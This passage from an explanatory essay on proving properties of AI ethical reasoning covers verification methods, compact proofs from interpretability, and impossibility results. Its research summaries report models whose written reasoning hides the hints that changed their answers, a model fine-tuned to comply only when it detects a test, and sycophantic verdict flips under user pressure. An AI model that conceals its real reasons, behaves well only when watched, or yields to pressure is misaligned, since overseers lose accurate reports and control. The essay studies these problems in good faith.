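If the probability of each reply is the same whatever the PIN is, the chatbot's replies cannot reveal the PIN, whether in digits, in words or through hints. This definition requires no list of forbidden phrases or theory of privacy. However, it compares two runs of the same network, and Ladner and colleagues point out that the first version of the standard specification language could not express such comparisons. The version released in 2026 can express them.

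A language model that reads the PIN will rarely satisfy the condition exactly, because almost any change in the input shifts the probabilities a little. The developer could allow a small tolerance, but small leaks can add up over many questions. Keeping the PIN out of the model's input is much simpler, because the two sides of the equation are then identical and no one has to analyse the weights. This doesn't work if the PIN was in the training data, since the weights may then encode it.

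Noninterference can also forbid too much. A bank's chatbot must be able to tell customers their own balances, so the specification needs exceptions for people who are entitled to the information. Some exceptions raise ethical questions, such as whether a chatbot with access to medical records should tell a paramedic about an unconscious patient's allergies. A developer who specifies several duties must also decide which prevails when they conflict. These decisions are much narrower than choosing a complete moral theory, and people can read them and object before anyone runs a verifier.

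## Proving something about the reasoning and not only the answer

The example of the two hospital systems showed that a proof about verdicts may not establish whether a network relies on the patient's consent or on a signed form in the file. A claim that a model's ethical *reasoning* is stable is about the computation that leads from the file to the verdict, and proving it requires premises that a guarantee about outputs doesn't need.

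### What the proof has to establish

Suppose a network approves an operation when its final score is positive, and the score is

s(x) = 4c(x) − 2 + r(x).

Here c(x) is a number that the network computes partway through, and r(x) is the combined effect of everything else in the file. To prove that consent decides the verdict on every file in X, somebody has to establish that:

- an internal quantity carries the ethical consideration, so that c(x) is 1 when the patient has consented and 0 otherwise, however the file is worded;
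- researchers can locate it, meaning that they can write down how to compute c from the activations;
- it causes the output, so that changing c from 0 to 1 and leaving the rest alone raises the score by 4;
- nothing else overrides it, which here means that r(x) stays strictly between −2 and 2 for every x in X.

The score is then positive whenever c is 1 and negative whenever c is 0.

Researchers usually test for causation by running the network, overwriting the activations that encode c, and seeing whether the verdict changes. A thousand successful interventions show only that nothing overrode c in those thousand files. If the phrase "the chief surgeon insists" pushes r up to 3 in some other file, the network will approve an operation that the patient refused. Ruling this out requires a verifier to prove a bound on r over all of X. The first premise is harder to verify, because checking that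 c tracks consent requires a formal definition of consent.

### Why written reasoning is not enough

When a model writes out its reasoning w before giving a verdict, the network processes both w and the original prompt x to produce that verdict. The written reasoning therefore influences the verdict, which has the form g(x, w). Anyone can look in w for the sentence "the patient has consented", which seems to supply c(x), but details in x can still affect the verdict without appearing in w.

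*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, measured how often a model's written reasoning leaves out a hint that changed its answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option. When adding the hint switched the model's answer to the hinted one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In the same way, a user's high status could change an ethical verdict while the written reasoning discussed only the patient's welfare.

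Both models are old now, and a model doesn't need to write anything down to follow a hint. On harder problems, the written reasoning serves as working memory, so it tends to reveal more. But newer models seem to need it less. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI also found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Even written reasoning that mentioned the real cause 99% of the time would support only a statistical bound.

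A developer could close the bypass by having one run of the model write the reasoning w and a fresh run, which receives only w, give the verdict. But the first run might still write "the patient has consented" because it found a signature, so the developer would have to prove something about that run's activations instead.

### Proofs built from an explanation

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used an account of a network's inner workings to prove a theorem about its performance. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's weights and activations, what algorithm it runs. The researchers trained 151 small one-layer transformers, each with about 8,300 parameters and a different random starting point, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks' average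 accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs was 99.92%.

They then examined the inside of one network and found a simple algorithm. Attention favours large numbers, and each increase of one multiplies a number's weight by about 3.4. The network then copies whatever it attends to. Given 12, 62, 30 and 61, it puts about 77% of its attention on 62 and nearly all the rest on 61, so it mostly copies 62. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Measurements on the other 150 networks fitted the same description.

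Each of their proofs has two parts. One is a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number, and the other is a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A mistaken explanation therefore can't produce a false theorem, though it can produce a uselessly low number. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such proof strategies and measured the length of each proof by the arithmetic it takes to run the program. A selection of their results, averaged over the 151 networks, looks like this:

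| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved | Quantities left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
| Check inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also treat all much smaller numbers alike | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, without an averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |
| Crude approximation of one component | 2 million | 0.0003% | 8,000 |

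Running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how it works. The next strategy uses the way attention averages the contributions of different numbers. To prove that the network is right about 5, 60, 20 and 10, it only has to check inputs that keep the largest number, 60, and the last one, 10, and fill the other two places with only 5s or only 20s. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points.

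The shortest proofs rely on the whole explanation. Since numbers well below the largest get almost no attention, the program can use a worst-case bound on their contribution instead of checking them one by one. But bounding each part of the network separately can weaken the guarantee. For example, if y and z lie between 0 and 1, the true minimum of 10y + (z − 10y) is 0, but minimizing the two terms separately gives −10. The averaging trick moves the predictable part of the second term, ½ − 10y, into the first. The terms become ½ and z − ½, and their separate minimums add up to 0. In the experiment, this kind of rewriting raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with roughly the same amount of computation.

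Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require and provide more understanding. They could not shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying, apparently because they did not know how the weights implement it. When they compared proofs of the same length across networks, the guarantees were generally better for networks whose attention came closer to the simple pattern in the explanation.

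Their main obstacle was the part of the model's computation that no explanation covers. The attention pattern comes from multiplying several matrices, and a simple approximation of the product has only a small error. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too high, which made the guarantee worthless. Suppose the hospital network has 10,000 unexplained effects on its score, each of at most 0.001. If they are independent and random in sign, they will usually add up to about 0.1 or less, which is harmless. But a proof has to allow for a total of 10, which is too large to guarantee that r stays below 2.

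Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. They suggest that future work might estimate the typical case instead of bounding the worst case. That could be informative about ordinary use, but it would not be a proof. The existing guarantees are also averages, so a network with a proved accuracy of 95.3% may still be wrong on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs.

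### From toy networks toward language models

Compact proofs have helped to settle a disagreement between explanations. Two research teams had studied networks that learn group operations, such as combining two shuffles of five objects, and had proposed contradictory mechanisms. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) offers a new explanation and converts it and the earlier ones into proofs. The new explanation gives tighter guarantees from shorter proofs, and for a substantial fraction of the networks the guaranteed accuracy is close to the true accuracy. A computer could measure the true accuracy by trying all 14,400 pairs of shuffles, so the proofs are valuable as a way to compare the explanations.

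*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) rates compact proofs highly for that purpose, but describes scaling them to much larger models while keeping the bounds informative as an open problem. One difficulty is that somebody had to write each proof by hand. Louis Jaburi and colleagues have been working on another approach, fine-tuning a network until it matches its explanation.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to generate a proof automatically, at least in principle. A crosscoder is a second network that describes the activations at many layers using one shared list of features. If the description is off by at most ε at one layer, and the next layer has a Lipschitz constant of K, then the error at the next layer is at most

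Kε + δ,

where δ is the new error that arises because the crosscoder doesn't fully capture what that layer does. With K = 2 and δ = 0.1, ten layers raise the limit from zero to about 102.

The paper applies this to TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The bounds are informative within a single MLP layer (one of the layers of weighted sums and nonlinear steps between the attention layers), but not for the whole model. Much of the error comes from several features acting on the same neuron. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts on average for only 30% of the total feature input to a neuron. Penalizing the overlap during training raised this share to 80%, but the crosscoder then described the activations about 20% less accurately. The same trade-off appeared in a 124-million-parameter version. The penalty is progress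 on the error term, but the 33-million-parameter model appears to be the largest for which anyone has reported informative compact-proof bounds, even for a single layer.

Zhang and colleagues, whose certificates for GPT-2 came up earlier, also certify properties of attention. For every small change to the vectors that represent the input, they bound how much attention goes to a chosen set of tokens and how spread out the attention is, and they check whether the tokens that receive the most attention stay the same. One could use this to certify that a network keeps attending to the words "has not agreed". One would still have to show that this attention affects the verdict and that nothing outweighs its effect.

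### How much anyone understands

A proof about ethical reasoning would need an account of the relevant mechanisms in a far larger model, and two leading teams have moved away from seeking complete accounts. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced this change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). A year later, Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic, from fully explaining neural networks to research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Translating activations into text is going better than producing complete accounts, which has proved difficult. Anthropic already bases monitors on such translations, though Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough as a primary line of defence.

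Some researchers are more hopeful. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the startup Goodfire, argues that the field misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. A famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks it was responding to a V shape they share. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron responses have one main job and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers currently understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

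Even if Cammarata is right, a proof would need more, because a verifier has to add up the worst possible effects of a neuron's weak activations. A person can set those activations aside and still understand the neuron well. The 90% figure depends on how one counts them, as the essay acknowledges. Such weak effects accumulated until they ruined the short proofs about the largest of four numbers.

It is also easy to find a false explanation of a network's reasoning. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the people's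 emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The same can happen when somebody searches a million neurons for one that tracks consent in 20 files. If every neuron switched on and off at random, about one would match all 20 by luck. Running the same search on an untrained network would help expose such a false discovery.

Translation into text has a similar weakness. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not explicitly reward truthful descriptions, so the two models could in principle use "consent" to mean a signed form and rebuild the activation just as well. The descriptions have still been useful.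 During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they indicated that the model had registered, but not written, that it was being tested, and other methods supported this.

Simpler tools might fit into a proof more easily. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which reads concepts from a model's intermediate layers more reliably than its predecessor. It applies one linear map at each layer. Verifiers handle linear maps exactly, so a specification could use a lens reading as its c(x). The developer would still have to show that the reading corresponds to its labeled concept for every text in X.

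### Identical test results and different norms

Part of the motivation for looking inside models is that outputs on a finite set of tests leave a great deal open. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, makes this precise. Let θ and θ′ be two hypotheses about the norms a system follows, and let E be a test procedure. The hypotheses are behaviourally equivalent under E if

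P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every set of results D that E could produce.

If two systems give the same results in testing, no analysis of those results can separate them, even if they would behave very differently elsewhere. The problem is worse if a system can detect signs that it is being tested, because it can follow one set of norms in tests and another in use. Santos-Grueiro, for example, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to behave differently depending on such signs. It complied perfectly when the prompt explicitly signalled a test, but its behaviour diverged when the prompt conveyed the same intent implicitly.

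Santos-Grueiro concludes that tests can measure compliance under the tested conditions, and that ruling out the alternatives would require information from inside the system. The argument about tests is sound, but it also applies to tests that record activations. Suppose someone adds a neuron that computes ReLU(x − 3) to the privacy chatbot from the first example. Its activation is zero at every pressure up to 3, so no test in that range will reveal it, whether the testers record replies or activations. The neuron is visible in the weights, but excluding hidden norms requires analysing what the weights do on all inputs, including those that don't look like tests.

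### Whether only behaviour matters

One might object that safety depends only on behaviour, so proofs about reasoning are unnecessary. An operation without consent harms the patient, whatever the network computed beforehand. The difference between the two hospital systems matters to patients only because the systems give different verdicts on forged signatures, and an ordinary proof about verdicts will distinguish them if X includes files with forged signatures. One can also express many claims about reasons as comparisons between outputs, as noninterference does for secrets. For example, one can show that a verdict doesn't depend on the patient's wealth by proving that changing the wealth never changes the verdict.

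This objection seems right for a network whose weights stay fixed. It also answers Santos-Grueiro's result, which concerns finite tests. A language model can detect a test only through its input, so a proof about its outputs on every possible input would cover inputs that look like tests and inputs that don't. Two systems that give the same outputs on every input could differ in their inner workings without anyone being worse off.

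Such a proof is hard to obtain. Gross and colleagues chose four numbers because that was the longest input for which they could feasibly run every case. Each further number multiplies the cases by 64, so this method is infeasible for prompts of 100 tokens. A proof about such prompts has to exploit regularities in the weights, although people may not need to understand those regularities. For example, α,β-CROWN splits neurons by sign without any information about what they represent. Where such general methods run out of time, an accurate explanation may make a proof short enough to finish, as it did for the task of finding the largest of four numbers.

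A developer who wants to protect patients can therefore state the requirement about verdicts and use knowledge of the network's internals where it shortens the proof. Claims about the system's reasons are harder to avoid when people rely on those reasons. A hospital ethics board might accept the system only if it approves operations because patients have consented, since the board cannot list every unusual file in advance. The developer would then have to prove that no other feature overrides consent, and the proof would still apply only to files in X.

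## Results on what no verifier can decide, and what they leave possible

Several papers argue that it is mathematically impossible to prove that an AI is aligned, meaning that it behaves as people intend. Many rely on a theorem about computer programs that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem is correct, but it implies much less about any particular model than some of these papers conclude.

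### No method works for every program

According to Rice's theorem, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. Applied to alignment, the argument has four premises:

- the verifier must handle every program that anyone could write;
- these programs may use unlimited time and memory;
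- the property depends only on what a program does, and some programs have it while others don't;
- the verifier must always stop and give the right answer.

Suppose such a verifier exists for the property "never reveals the address". For any program M and input w, we can write a new program that silently runs M on w and reveals the address if that run finishes. The new program never reveals the address exactly when M runs forever on w, so the verifier's answer would settle whether M finishes on w.

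Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually finishes. If such an algorithm existed, we could use it to write a program G that reads a program's code, checks whether that program finishes when given its own code, and then does the opposite. Given its own code, G would finish if and only if it ran forever. This is a contradiction, so neither the algorithm nor the verifier can exist.

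Rice's theorem concerns the results that programs return, but a program can do harm without returning one. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) therefore restates the theorem for the actions a program performs while running. The proof is essentially the one above.

Even a short, readable program can be impossible to judge with current knowledge. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that checks each even number from 4 upward and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is harmless exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when Pérez-Acle wrote. Running the program would eventually open the safe if the conjecture is false, but it could never show that the safe will stay closed.

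### One model is a different case

The first premise does not hold for a company that wants to verify a single model. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but the company needs an answer about only one. It may find a proof that works only because of that model's particular features.

The second premise fails too. A deployed model has fixed weights, computes with numbers of finite precision and reads a limited amount of text, so it has finitely many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and room for 1,000 of them, the number of full-length prompts is

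100,000^1,000 = 10^5,000.

Shorter prompts add only about one part in 100,000. A program could run the model on each prompt and check every reply, so the question is decidable, meaning some algorithm is guaranteed to answer it. But nobody could finish the search. If there were a computer for each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe, and each computer tested 10^20 prompts a second for 30 billion years, together they would test about 10^118 prompts.

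The search also requires a property that a program can check for each reply. Suppose the model writes programs, and the requirement is that none of them would ever open the safe, however long it ran. The Goldbach program fits into one reply, so this requirement can be hard to check even when the list of replies is finite. Amer and colleagues prove that for any limit on output length, a filter exists that makes no mistakes, but that for some requirements no algorithm can construct that filter when given the limit. A time limit on the programs removes this difficulty, because the verifier can then run each one until its time is up.

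### How hard the remaining questions are

Complexity theory measures how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. In the best-known result about neural networks, Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete (Großmann 2026, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*). The problem is to decide whether a given network has an input that satisfies a given list of linear conditions on its inputs and outputs. Anyone can check a proposed input quickly, but every known method for finding one takes exponential time in the worst case.

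A small example shows where the difficulty comes from. Consider a logic puzzle with two statements, a and b, of which at least one must be true and at least one false. Let a and b be inputs between 0 and 1, and let the network compute

y = min(1, a + b) + min(1, 2 − a − b) − t(a) − t(b),

where t(a) = a − ReLU(2a − 1), which is zero only when a is 0 or 1. ReLUs can also compute the minimum, since min(1, s) = 1 − ReLU(1 − s). The output reaches 2 only if both inputs are exactly 0 or 1 and both conditions hold, as when a is 1 and b is 0. Proving that y always stays below 2 would therefore amount to proving that the puzzle has no solution. The same translation works for puzzles with thousands of statements, so a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also be fast on every such puzzle.

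Theorists usually study transformers as networks that accept or reject a text. If acceptance stands for misconduct, verifying good conduct means proving that the network accepts nothing. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) show in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* that whether an encoder accepts any input at all is undecidable for the idealized encoders theorists commonly study. The problem becomes decidable if the encoder uses fixed-width numbers, as real computers do, but some versions are still NEXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

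In *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) study transformers with unique hard attention, in which each position attends only to the position with the highest score. They prove that it is EXPSPACE-complete to decide whether such a transformer accepts at least one text, or whether two of them accept exactly the same texts. This puts both problems among the hardest that a computer can solve with exponential memory. Under standard assumptions, any algorithm for either problem takes at least doubly exponential time in the worst case.

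The reason is that small transformers can count extremely high. Bergsträßer and colleagues construct a family of them whose size grows only polynomially with a number n, but whose shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2^n) symbols. For n = 10, that is more than 10^308. A verifier looking for misconduct would have to deal with a counterexample too long to write down. No deployed model could read such a text, so this source of difficulty disappears if the specification covers only prompts that fit in the model's input. Anyone can check a counterexample that fits by running the model, which puts the problem back in NP. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave to future work the corresponding question about fixed-precision softmax transformers, which are closer to commercial models.

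The strongest result, undecidability for softmax transformers, is attributed to *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2026), by Marco Sälzer and four coauthors. It covers transformers without position encodings, which mark each token's place in the sequence. Each number in these transformers is finite but can be arbitrarily precise. Commercial models typically store each number in 16 bits or fewer, so the result doesn't apply to them.

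Ayushi Agarwal's *No Certificate for Alignment* (2026) applies similar reasoning directly to alignment. According to Großmann's summary, deciding whether a system satisfies a non-trivial alignment property on all its possible inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward networks, which pass each input through their layers once, and undecidable for architectures that can run any program. There are also cryptographic arguments that some hidden behaviours cannot be found efficiently from a network's weights.

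### Testing the impossibility arguments

Pérez-Acle considers an AI agent that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code whether each one may run. The gatekeeper's rulebook may certify a program as harmless only on evidence that a machine can check. For every sound rulebook, Pérez-Acle constructs a harmless program that the rulebook fails to certify and that is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checking code. The program searches for a certificate of its own harmlessness and, if it finds one, opens a safe that is meant to stay closed. A sound rulebook can never certify this program, so the safe stays closed and the program is harmless.

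When running time is limited, a similar program simulates the gatekeeper's verdict on it and then does the opposite. The program can do this only if it has time to finish the simulation, so a gatekeeper that is always right must spend about as long as the limit on some programs. This argument doesn't rule out a verifier that takes 100 seconds to analyse a network that answers in a thousandth of a second. Pérez-Acle doesn't claim that deployed agents fail, and found in simulations with 2.2 million random programs that the obstacle comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones.

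*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) adds an argument from Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. Under the theorem, any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer can list, leaves some true statements unprovable. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that an AGI could be safe without anyone being able to prove it. This cannot happen if the model has finitely many inputs and a program can check the property in question, because the record of running every case is a proof. That proof might be 10^5,000 lines long, but Gödel's theorem does not concern the length of proofs.

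Gumbau Mezquita grants that the safety of one fixed, finite system is decidable, though perhaps not in a practical amount of time, but then considers a guarantee that covers finite systems of every size, since an AGI might turn itself into any of them. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. People can still prove particular statements of this kind. For example, a program that never receives an address cannot reveal it, however much memory the computer has. Whether a guarantee survives when a system modifies itself is a separate problem, and Löb's theorem, which is related to Gödel's, is also relevant to it.

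Gödel's name reached a wider audience in June 2026, when NIST, the US standards agency, announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, the paper behind the announcement, adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem. Its proof goes as follows:

1. Choose a number n. For a forbidden prompt x, consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".
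2. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts but only finitely many programs of up to n bits, so the statement is true of some prompts.
3. Suppose somebody could prove it for one of them. A program could then search through all possible proofs until it found such a prompt, and output it.
4. That program has to contain the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits, and a fixed amount of other code. If n is large, the program is shorter than n bits, which contradicts the statement it found a proof of.

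So for large n, nobody can prove the statement about any forbidden prompt. But the statement concerns the length of programs that print the prompt, and a filter can block a prompt without proving anything about program lengths. The conclusion that some prompt will evade any policy therefore doesn't follow, and it is false for a chatbot that blocks every prompt or answers only a hundred approved questions. Vassilev's second theorem, for prompts of limited length, uses the same statement and has the same gap. The long record of successful attacks is still reason enough to follow NIST's practical advice to keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails and prepare to recover from failures.

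Amer and colleagues prove a more careful result about filters for models that can produce every possible text. A filter can block all forbidden outputs and pass all permitted ones exactly when an algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. If no algorithm can decide this, every filter that blocks all the forbidden outputs also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. They point out that this sets no minimum on how often a filter makes mistakes in ordinary use.

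*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the broadest claim, that safe machine learning is a logical contradiction. Yao argues that developers use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for a task, but would need such a list to produce the examples that make the system safe. This confuses the rules for doing a task with the requirements on the result. Nobody can write down how to recognize a stop sign, but one line is enough to state local robustness for a network that recognizes them.

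Yao also argues that safe systems have zero volume among all possible systems, so finding one is like hitting an infinitely thin target. Yao defines a system as perfectly safe if none of its outputs does any harm. A network that always refuses would qualify if refusals are harmless. If it scores refusing far above every other output, it will still refuse after any small change to its weights, so such networks have positive volume. The claim therefore needs another premise, which Yao's summary includes, that at least one safety rule depends on real-world context missing from the training data. This dependence is a serious problem for a requirement like "never cause harm", but a developer can write narrower requirements that contain no such rule.

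Yao also shows that verifying safety is coNP-complete. Proving that a ReLU network has no counterexample is coNP-complete too, but verifiers often succeed.

### What the replies cost

Worst-case hardness concerns the most difficult cases in a class, which a developer may never meet. Verifiers settled 94% of the questions in the 2026 competition even though the general problem is NP-complete. Amer and colleagues give the example of an operating-system kernel that researchers proved correct, although no method can decide the correctness of every program. Großmann accepts that worst-case results do not rule out guarantees for restricted systems, but considers them the right standard for general guarantees. That seems right for a company promising that all its future models will be verifiable, but it does not count against a finished proof about one model. Such a proof does not guarantee future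 success, however, since a verifier may run out of time on the next model, or on the same model after an update.

Developers can also avoid the problem by building systems that are easy to verify. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that people should rely on AI systems that come with checkable proofs. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because a checker can reject any system that lacks a proof. Pérez-Acle reaches a compatible conclusion, that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. It doesn't have to classify every program correctly. However, a checker that requires proofs also rejects safe systems that lack them, and today it would reject almost every large language model.

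*Machines That Halt Resolve the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2025), by Gabriel de Melo and colleagues, proposes building AI systems from operations already proved aligned and requiring every run to end. Requiring every run to end does not by itself make a system's behavior decidable. For example, a program could read a number k, run M for k steps, and reveal the address if M has finished by then. This program always stops, but whether it ever reveals the address depends on whether M ever finishes, which no algorithm can decide for every M. The developer must also limit the inputs or choose operations simple enough to reason about for all inputs.

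Operations that are each aligned can also cause harm when combined. Reading a customer's file and sending an email are both harmless for an office assistant, but doing one after the other can leak the file. A proof would have to cover the permitted combinations as well as each operation. A developer can exclude combinations to keep the proof manageable, but each exclusion limits what the assistant can do.

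Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) applies the same strategy to corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown. The proposed agent has five separate objectives in strict order of priority, with deference to humans ranked above the task. Nayebi proves that such an agent accepts shutdown in a formal model of the decision, and bounds the probability of a violation over many steps when the agent has learned its objectives imperfectly. If an attacker can alter the agent arbitrarily, whether it will ever violate corrigibility is again undecidable, so Nayebi certifies safety only over a limited number of steps. The guarantee also depends on these ranked objectives, which ordinary training does not give a language model. A developer would have to build a different kind of agent or prove that the trained model acts like one.

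## What tests and statistical bounds can establish

A single counterexample refutes the claim that a model's verdicts are stable for every conversation in a set X. The counterexample can be a pair of prompts that deserve the same verdict but get different ones, and showing this requires neither a verifier nor access to the weights. It therefore makes sense to test whether today's models are stable before asking anyone to prove it.

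If a model always picks the most likely token, a single verdict that changes after an edit is a counterexample. But if it samples tokens at random, it can give different verdicts on the same prompt. A tester then has to show that the edit changes the probability of a verdict, by comparing results from edited prompts with results from repeated runs of the original.

### Rewording the question

In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study of Reddit dilemmas, four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decided whether the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one was at fault.

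| Change | Verdicts affected |
|---|---|
| None (at least one of three runs differed) | 8.3% |
| Small edits, such as a different time of day | 7.5% |
| A persuasive remark | 10.8% |
| The story retold from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system message | 22.5% |
| No list of verdicts to choose from | 55.0% |

Small edits may have a slight effect, although the first two figures make them seem to matter no more than chance. Those figures aren't quite comparable, because a single extra run of the original story would differ from the usual verdict less than 8.3% of the time. Retelling the story has a clear effect, which is largest when the story moves into the third person.

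The last three rows come from 100 dilemmas chosen so that each verdict was equally common, which gives borderline cases more weight. The 55% also includes sorting errors, since another model had to turn free-form advice into a verdict, and two people who sorted such replies agreed on only 66% of them. But moving identical instructions from one message to another changed more than a fifth of the verdicts, even though the move adds no moral information.

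Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 1.35 million trials on ten newer models. Some prompts asked whether the model approved of an action and others whether it opposed it. A coherent model's probabilities of answering "yes" to the two questions should add up to 1. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, they added up to 0.09 on average when "yes" was the first option, so it usually answered "no" to both. Listing "no" first raised the sum to about 0.51. (Huang could decode fewer of this model's answers than planned, so these figures are rough.)

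GPT-5.6 Luna would pass this check, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral letters, the model favored the affirmative option by 0.42 on a scale with a maximum of 1. All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting showed at least one bias of this kind.

Huang also found that numerical ratings of the same actions varied much less between wordings than yes-or-no answers did. When models gave their decisions in free text and other models classified them, the classifications agreed well with the ratings. Some of the instability therefore comes from forcing a judgement into a single word, and developers can avoid it by asking for ratings or free-text answers instead.

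A harder test changes what happens if the model does nothing. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) contains 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one, a friend will put an injured deer out of its misery only if told to. In the other, the friend will do it unless told to stop. A model that answers "no" to intervening in both versions lets the deer suffer in the first and die in the second. Eight mostly older models chose inaction in both versions of 6% to 55% of the dilemmas, depending on the model. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had the lowest rate, intervened in both versions of another 23%.

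These rates are high partly because Lee and colleagues kept dilemmas on which simulated philosophers disagreed. Double inaction averaged about 12% on a random sample of the dilemmas they left out, compared with 30% on the ones they kept. Someone who thinks causing a death is worse than allowing one could also defend different choices in the two versions. The results are counterexamples only under a definition of moral equivalence that treats acting and not acting alike.

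### Pressure and long conversations

Some models also change their verdicts when users disagree with them. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven recent models on 240 short moral stories. They showed each model its earlier answer, added one line from the user and asked again. They then compared the result with the same exchange without that line. The line followed a fixed template, so it could not contain an argument about the case. When it stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than without it, Claude Sonnet 5 about 26 points more often, and Claude Opus 5 no more often.

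The ranking depends on the kind of pressure. When the user mildly disputed the answer without stating an opinion, GPT-5 mini moved by only 5 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved by 22. A company could make either model look steady by choosing which kind of pressure to report. The results also depend on the choice of stories. Claude Sonnet 5 moved by 92 points on the ten stories where its own first answers were most divided, and by about 18 on stories where all 21 of its first answers had agreed. In the data behind *Who Flips?* (2026), plausible counterarguments were also more likely to make models give up correct answers on moral disputes than on mathematics.

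Unrelated text can also affect how a model answers moral questions. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Bad company corrupts good morals*, gave ten mostly older models long, bleak stories and then asked them standard multiple-choice questions about morality, with the temperature at zero. After 100 first-person accounts of extreme violence, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 60% to 49% and Mistral-7B's from 53% to 39%, while Nemotron-49B's hardly changed. This is close to a direct test of stability over time.

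Changes of verdict during a conversation are harder to judge, because the user may have offered good reasons. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), models kept the same verdict from the first turn to the fifth in only 31.5% of conversations. The most common shifts were from a neutral answer to one side or the other, and some of these may have been reasonable. In the discussions between people and chatbots studied in *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), changes of stance became rarer over time, and after about twenty turns both sides mostly kept their positions, so a model that has drifted to the wrong view by then may not change back.

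### Cheating that spreads between agents

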